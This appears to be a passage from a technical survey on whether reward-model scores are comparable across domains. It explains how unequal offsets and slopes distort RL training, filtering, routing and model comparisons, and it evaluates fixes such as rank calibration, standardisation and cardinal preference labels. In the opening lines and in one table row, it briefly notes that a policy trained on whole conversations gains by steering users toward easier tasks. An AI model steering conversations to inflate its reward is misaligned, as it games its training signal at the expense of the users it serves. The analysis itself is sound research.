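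Scalar invariance would not remove every incentive for a policy to steer the conversation. Even a perfect measure of quality would reward the policy for moving to easier tasks, because Z′(x₂) is larger for prompts on which the policy can easily write good answers.

### Thresholds, routing and averages

Developers also use scores outside training, where the level of invariance they need depends on which scores they compare. Best-of-N sampling compares answers to one prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for it, whatever the size of the gaps between its scores.

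Some methods compare score gaps or variances across prompts, which requires metric invariance when the scores come from a reward model. *RS-DPO* (2024) describes preference pairs with a large gap as easy and those with a small gap as hard. If a developer keeps only pairs with a gap of at least 1, the answers have to differ in quality by at least 0.5 where the slope is 2, but by at least 2 where the slope is 0.5. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) selects training prompts by the variance of the rewards for several answers. Its rewards come from automatic checks, but if they came from a reward model with these two slopes, the same spread of quality would produce 16 times as much variance in the domain with the steeper slope, and the method could select most of its prompts from that domain.

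Comparing two language models by their average reward on the same mixture of prompts can rank them incorrectly if the reward model's slope, the change in reward per unit of quality, differs between domains. Suppose half the prompts are code and half are chat, and model A is better than model B by 0.5 units of quality in code but worse by 1 unit in chat. A is worse on average. But if the slopes are 2 in code and 0.5 in chat, A scores 1 point higher in code and 0.5 points lower in chat, so it gets the higher average reward.

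A single cutoff for all domains requires more. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both code and chat, and the reward model adds one point to code. If a developer keeps answers that score above 1.5, 31% of the code answers pass but only 7% of the chat answers. A dataset that was half code becomes 82% code, and much of that code is worse than some of the chat answers the filter removed. One fixed cutoff would work if answers of the cutoff quality got the same score in every domain, but changing the cutoff could break that match. Even with full scalar invariance, answers with equal scores can differ somewhat in expected quality, as Sočan's formula showed.

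Routing means choosing which language model should handle a prompt, and the level of invariance it needs depends on the rule. If a system gets answers from two models and shows the higher-scoring answer, only the order of the scores matters. If it can send only a tenth of all prompts to an expensive model, and picks those where the score would rise most, the slopes must be equal across tasks. If it sends a prompt to the expensive model whenever the cheap model's answer scores below 2, both the slopes and the offsets must be equal.

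| Use | Effect of unequal offsets | Effect of unequal slopes | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | None | None | Configural |
| GRPO on single replies | None | None | Configural |
| RLOO or Dr. GRPO on single replies | None | Steep domains get more weight | Metric |
| Choosing pairs by score gap, or prompts by reward variance | None | Steep domains are over-represented | Metric |
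| Comparing language models on the same mixed prompts | None | Steep domains get more weight | Metric |
| Training on whole conversations | The policy gains by steering | Steep domains get more weight | Scalar |
| One cutoff for filtering or routing | Standards differ between domains | Standards differ between domains | Scalar |
| Comparing average reward between domains | Bias looks like quality | Differences in quality look too large or too small | Scalar |

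### Is invariance a precondition for comparison?

Survey researchers disagree about whether they need invariance before they compare groups. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that simple arithmetic causes much of the failure, so a failed test does not always mean that people in different countries understand the questions differently. Most survey questions offer a fixed set of answers, and when a country's average is near one end of the scale, there is little room for variation. A yes-or-no item has a variance of 0.25 if half of the respondents agree and about 0.05 if 95% do. The items then correlate differently in different countries, even if everyone understands them in the same way. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) support the argument with a mathematical proof in *Against the Mainstream*, a later reply to critics.

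This arithmetic applies to human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, but not directly to the scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model, which have no upper or lower limit. If most coding answers get a 5, the ratings can't separate good code from excellent code, and an invariant reward model could appear to have a different slope for coding.

Welzel and colleagues also conclude that non-invariance does not affect how a measure relates to other variables. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reject several of their arguments as conceptually and statistically incorrect. They object that Welzel and colleagues lack enough theory to support treating the survey items as formative, meaning that the items make up a value instead of reflecting it. They also object that checking a measure against outside variables already assumes that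 the measure is comparable between groups. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Poortinga and colleagues accept that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but they use simulations and survey data to argue that results can fit a theory and still be biased.

For reward models, part of this dispute is a matter of algebra. Within one domain, the score c + a × q has the same correlation with any other variable as q does, provided that c and a are constant and a is positive. Unequal offsets and slopes between domains therefore can't affect correlations within a domain, and Welzel and colleagues are right about those. For the same reason, strong correlations with human ratings in every domain are no evidence that a program and a poem with equal scores are equally good, so the objections of Meuleman and colleagues hold for that comparison.

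*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the cultural values that 20 language models express. The models' absolute scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale with the role, topic or language of the questions, but their ranking stayed fairly stable, so the paper relies on the ranking. Best-of-N sampling also uses only the ranking of responses, so a developer who uses a reward model for nothing else doesn't need to test its offsets. If the developer later applies a cutoff to the same scores, success with best-of-N sampling doesn't show that the cutoff is fair.

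If quality is formative, made up of accuracy, style and safety in proportions that depend on the domain, a factor model may reject invariance even though nothing is wrong with the scores. But a developer who discards every answer that scores below 3 still assumes that a program with a score of 3 is as good as a poem with a score of 3.

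## Methods for making scores comparable

A developer who finds that invariance fails can rescale the scores, collect labels that connect the domains, or change how the reward model represents answers. Each fix depends on an assumption that ordinary preference pairs can't confirm.

| Repair | Highest level it can restore | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing scores with ranks within each prompt | Scalar | Quality has the same distribution on every prompt |
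| Standardising scores within each domain | Scalar | Quality has the same average and spread in every domain |
| Dividing by the spread of each group of answers | Metric | Quality varies equally on every prompt |
| Comparing answers to different prompts | Scalar | People apply one standard to every task, equally consistently |
| Labelling the strength of each preference | Metric | Equal strength means an equal gap in quality in every domain |
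| Matching the domains' internal states | Scalar | Answers with matching internal states are equally good |
| Suppressing a feature | Configural | The feature never matters in itself |
| Separate scores for each domain | None between domains | Nobody needs to compare the domains |

### Ranks within a prompt

Balashankar and colleagues replace each score with a rank, a step they call calibration. Before training, the original language model writes K answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. Any later answer to that prompt then gets

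calibrated score = share of the K answers that score lower + half the share that tie

An answer that beats 84 of 100 others gets a calibrated score of 0.84. Adding a constant to the raw scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect the calibrated scores. If there are no ties, the original model's own calibrated scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. With K = 100 comparison answers, as in the experiments, there is at least a 95% chance that every estimate for a given prompt is within 0.14 of its exact value.

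To show that ordinary scores need this step, the researchers took 100 answers to each of 10 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and plotted their scores against their ranks. Perfectly calibrated scores would lie on a straight line, but on most prompts the points were far from it, and how far varied by prompt. This shows that the distribution of scores differs between prompts, but it isn't evidence of bias, because the distribution of answer quality may differ too.

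In training for helpfulness and harmlessness, calibration gave higher win rates than competing methods at the same divergence from the original model. On summarization, it did about as well as the best of them. A larger reward model, which agreed with people's choices about 77% of the time, judged the responses. Each task had its own reward model, so the experiment didn't test whether calibration makes scores comparable between tasks.

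### Standardising within a domain

A simpler method is to subtract the average score in a domain and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a domain's scores are c + a × q, and its answers have an average quality of μ with a standard deviation of σ. Ignoring errors, the result is

(c + aq − (c + aμ)) / (aσ) = (q − μ) / σ

Standardising removes the offset c and the slope a, but the resulting scores depend on μ and σ instead. If the domains differ in average quality or spread, it removes that real difference along with the bias.

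Take a reward model that is already invariant, with scores equal to quality. Suppose that on every coding prompt, quality has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while on every chat prompt the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

| Answer | Quality and original score | Rank within its prompt | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Code | 2 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Chat | 0.5 | 0.84 | 1 |
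| Chat | 1 | 0.98 | 2 |

The two answers with a quality of 1 had the same score before the repair but have very different scores after it. A chat answer with a quality of 0.5 now gets the same score as a program with a quality of 2. Half a unit of improvement in chat also raises the score as much as a whole unit in code, so the repair has broken both scalar and metric invariance. A developer with anchors can avoid this by choosing a constant and a multiplier for each domain that make the anchors' scores match across domains.

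Standardising scores by domain keeps the differences in level between prompts in the same domain, which ranking removes. Those differences can be worth keeping, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski got worse selections when they removed them.

*ReCal* (Yu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) normalises scores by dataset to train a router, a small language model that chooses which of six others to consult about a question. The router answers each question four times. For each of five rewards, including correctness and format, ReCal subtracts the mean score of the four answers and divides by the standard deviation. It then takes a weighted sum of the results, using fixed weights, and multiplies it by a factor between 0.8 and 1.25 that is higher for questions on which the four answers differ more. Finally, it standardises the results within each dataset.

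By that stage the values for each question already sum to zero, so there is no offset left to remove. Most of any difference in slope is gone too. The last step mainly prevents the preceding factor from giving one dataset more weight than another.

The full method averaged 48.1% exactly correct answers across seven question-answering datasets, compared with 45.6% without the factor and the standardisation by dataset. The researchers didn't test the standardisation separately. The main reward was overlap with a known answer, so the result is only indirect evidence about a preference-trained reward model's scores.

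### Dividing by the spread of a group

GRPO removes differences in slope by dividing by each group's standard deviation, but critics object that this gives some questions too much weight. Suppose eight answers earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The standard deviation is 0.50 if four are right and 0.33 if seven are, so dividing by it multiplies the advantages by 2 in the first case and by 3 in the second. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for such rewards the standard deviation equals the size of the training update, so evenly split groups would have the most influence without the division.

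Dividing by the standard deviation equalises nearly unanimous and split groups, giving the advantages in each a root mean square of 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes nearly unanimous groups as getting larger advantages than split ones. In a group with seven right answers and one wrong, that is true only of the wrong answer, whose advantage is −2.65, while the right answers get 0.38 each.

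*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per prompt, the division preserves only the sign of the difference between their scores. Whether the gap is 0.01 or 10, the two scores become +1 and −1.

Small gaps between scores may also be mostly noise. Wang and Liu (2026) prove in *RAGEN-2* a lower limit on the error in GRPO's estimate of a prompt's gradient. For a given amount of noise, this limit doubles when the variance of the rewards halves. The problem arises when the answers are about equally good and the noise stays the same, but not when a shallow slope shrinks the noise along with the signal.

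The practical effect of the division is unclear. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared versions of GRPO on school mathematics with a model of about a billion parameters. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division and also changes how the loss accounts for length, reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The difference was about as large as the variation between runs. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the update size to each prompt.

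These studies of mathematics and other checkable tasks use rewards whose scale is the same on every prompt. With a learned reward model, leaving out the division by the standard deviation brings back any differences in slope. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch doesn't remove those differences, because it rescales every domain by the same number. Using one standard deviation per domain would weight the domains equally while letting groups with larger gaps count for more within each domain. It would still assume that the quality of responses to the same prompt varies by the same amount in every domain.

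### Comparing answers to different prompts

New labels can provide information that the original comparisons lack. If people judged which of two answers to different prompts did its own task better, enough of these judgments would determine every score in the dataset up to a single shared constant, which doesn't affect comparisons between scores.

Sun and colleagues argue that comparisons across prompts also produce more accurate labels. Some prompts get better answers than others, so two answers to different prompts usually differ more in quality than two answers to the same prompt. If the log-odds of a correct label equal the gap in quality, and gaps within a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, annotators label about 67% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If comparing across prompts doubles the variance of the gaps, the figure rises to 73%.

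In one study, reward models trained on 40,000 pairs of answers to different prompts did better in best-of-N sampling than those trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The researchers then varied how much the answers to the same prompt differed by scoring ten answers and pairing either the two middle ones or the best and the worst. Comparing across prompts helped most with the middle pairs, and randomly chosen pairs were about as similar as the middle pairs.

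However, the labels came from existing "golden" reward models instead of people. Those models' offsets may be arbitrary, and a new reward model trained on their comparisons would learn the same offsets. Best-of-N sampling can't detect this, because it only compares answers to the same prompt. The experiments also kept the helpfulness and harmlessness data separate, so they never linked two kinds of task.

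People may not be able to make these comparisons well. The theory assumes that a gap of a given size is as easy to see between prompts as within one. If people were only half as consistent between prompts, the 73% in the example would fall to 63%, below the original 67%. Comparing a program with a poem could easily be that much harder than comparing two programs.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments with small reward models suggest that people's ratings carry some information across prompts. But all the prompts were general requests, and the PRISM annotators sometimes gave different ratings when they rated the same thing twice.

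### Labelling the strength of a preference

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that labels showing only which answer is better can't always identify the best language model. Suppose model A gives better medical advice and model B writes more polished prose. Two developers may agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. Their labels would be identical, so any algorithm would choose the same model for both, and it would be the wrong model for one of them.

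They therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs, in a dataset called CardinalPrefs. A reward model can learn from these prices by minimising

loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − price)²

This method removes the link between slopes and annotator consistency. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, annotators' random errors shrink the score gap. With this method the errors average out, so an improvement to a mathematics solution and an improvement to a short story get equal score gaps if people would, on average, pay the same for each. Offsets still cancel when one score is subtracted from another, and Whitfill and Slocum's uniqueness theorem leaves a free constant for every prompt, so the method can restore metric invariance but not scalar invariance.

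In one test, labellers chose between two language models that differed on only three prompts. An algorithm that used the prices picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for one that used only the choices. The researchers then trained language models on each kind of label, without a separate reward model. These models picked the better answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When pairs counted in proportion to their price, the model trained on prices scored 56.7%, compared with 52.8% for the model trained on choices. On pairs that differed mainly in style, the model trained on prices did worse, scoring 55.6% compared with 66.7%.

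Nobody paid, and people may not mean what they say about hypothetical money. As a check on quality, the researchers report that the prices have a smooth distribution with a single peak. This doesn't show that two people would put the same price on the same improvement, or that one person would give the same price twice. The researchers also divided each labeller's prices by the standard deviation of that labeller's prices. If one labeller had mostly judged code and another mostly stories, this would have removed real differences between the domains, just as standardising scores does.

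A price also measures how much an improvement is worth, which can differ from how much better the answer is. Fixing a small bug in a payment system may be worth far more than turning a dull birthday poem into a good one. Worth may be the right quantity for a developer deciding where to concentrate training, but it may not be for one who wants a score of 3 to mean the same standard of work on every task.

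Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to infer strength from signals that need no extra question, such as how quickly someone chose. Some people are faster than others, so the method ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest only within a group, such as those made by one annotator. If the method ranks two comparisons and the score gaps in favour of the chosen answers are s₁ and s₂, the probability of that ranking is

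exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

Training raises the probability of the ranking, so the comparison ranked first tends to get the wider gap. The 1 in each denominator stands for a gap of zero, which always ranks last, so training also pushes both gaps to be positive. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

The method worked well on artificial data, but real response times from MultiPref helped little. Annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify their choices, which may have obscured how long they took to choose. Using their ratings of whether a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which was not significant (p = .41). Using agreement among the four annotators of each pair raised it by 3.0 points.

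However, agreement is a poor signal for comparing slopes because it is low when annotators' tastes differ, even if each has a strong preference. Differing tastes are also one reason slopes are unequal. If a developer ranks code only against code and stories only against stories, the rankings contain no information about how the gaps in code compare with the gaps in stories. RewardBench 2 mostly tests the order of answers to one prompt, so the 3.0-point gain is not evidence of metric invariance.

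### Making domains look alike

Rescaling and stronger labels can't help if the reward model measures different things in different domains. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, try to make the model use the same concepts in both. Their method, DIAL, needs preference pairs from one domain, the source, and only unlabelled answers from the other, the target. Training alternates between two steps:

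1. A small network called a critic learns to tell the two domains apart from the reward model's internal states.
2. The reward model changes its internal states to make the domains harder to tell apart, while also learning the preferences in the source domain.

The critic measures the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of internal states. Wu and Choudhury prove that the error in the target domain is at most the error in the source domain plus a multiple of the distance between the domains. They define a single true reward for both domains, so the result gives little assurance of accuracy in the target domain if the network produces similar internal states for answers that aren't equally good.

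| Transfer | Measure | Source labels only | DIAL | With target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | Accuracy | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal text to ordinary Reddit posts | Accuracy | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten safety examples to a full dataset | Accuracy | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| Fragments of arguments to whole essays | Correlation with human scores | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

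The first three transfers stay within the same kind of task. In the largest change, from fragments to essays, DIAL closed less than a fifth of the gap to a model trained on target labels. None of the tests involved domains as different as code and poetry.

Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the method can match the wrong things. In their example, the source task is to pick the vegetable out of a group of fruits, and the target task is to pick the fruit out of a group of vegetables. The network could represent the fruits in one task like the vegetables in the other without learning the idea of an odd one out. Similarly, a reward model could match jokes in wedding speeches with jokes in safety manuals and reward both.

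Matching the domains has the same side effect as standardising. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the values in its internal state, so if these states have the same distribution in both domains, the scores do too. Code and chat would then get the same average score even if the code responses were much better.

A narrower approach is to suppress the effect of particular features on the score. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for the neurons most closely associated with five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks. Their method holds these neurons at their median values when the reward model scores an answer.

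The comparison with simpler corrections shows that treating a feature as irrelevant everywhere can lower accuracy on some pairs. For the reward model FsfairX, a fixed penalty on length raised accuracy from 78% to 85% on pairs where the better answer was shorter, but lowered it from 95% to 93% where the better answer was longer. Holding the neurons fixed avoided this loss but raised accuracy by only about 0.1 points on each set. Neither approach can give length a positive weight in tutorials and no weight in factual answers.

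### Separate scores

A developer can instead give up the common scale and judge each task by its own criteria. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for every prompt. One language model reads the prompt and writes a weighted list of criteria, and another scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 on each criterion. The final score is the average of this result, an overall rating and, if the prompt contains rules that a program can check, the share of those rules that the answer follows.

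With one language model as the judge, this method raised the overall score on RewardBench 2 from 80.0 to 85.1. The largest gains were on precise instructions (9.2 points) and questions with several right answers (8.7 points). Four language models trained on such scores improved by an average of 4.7 to 8.7 points across five benchmarks.

Sharing a range of 0 to 1 doesn't make the scores comparable. Suppose an answer gets 0.6 on its criteria and 0.6 overall, and the three parts have equal weight. Its score is 0.6 if the prompt has no checkable rules. If the prompt has one easy rule, such as a generous word limit, and the answer follows it, the score rises to 0.73. This offset does no harm in Weng and colleagues' training, which subtracts the average score for each prompt, but it would matter if a developer used one cutoff for all prompts.

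Developers can also train a separate reward model for each domain. Each model can use whatever weights suit its task, and best-of-N sampling still works. But some requests don't fit into one domain. If a user asks for a program with a witty manual, the developer has to decide how much wit makes up for a bug, which again requires a common scale.
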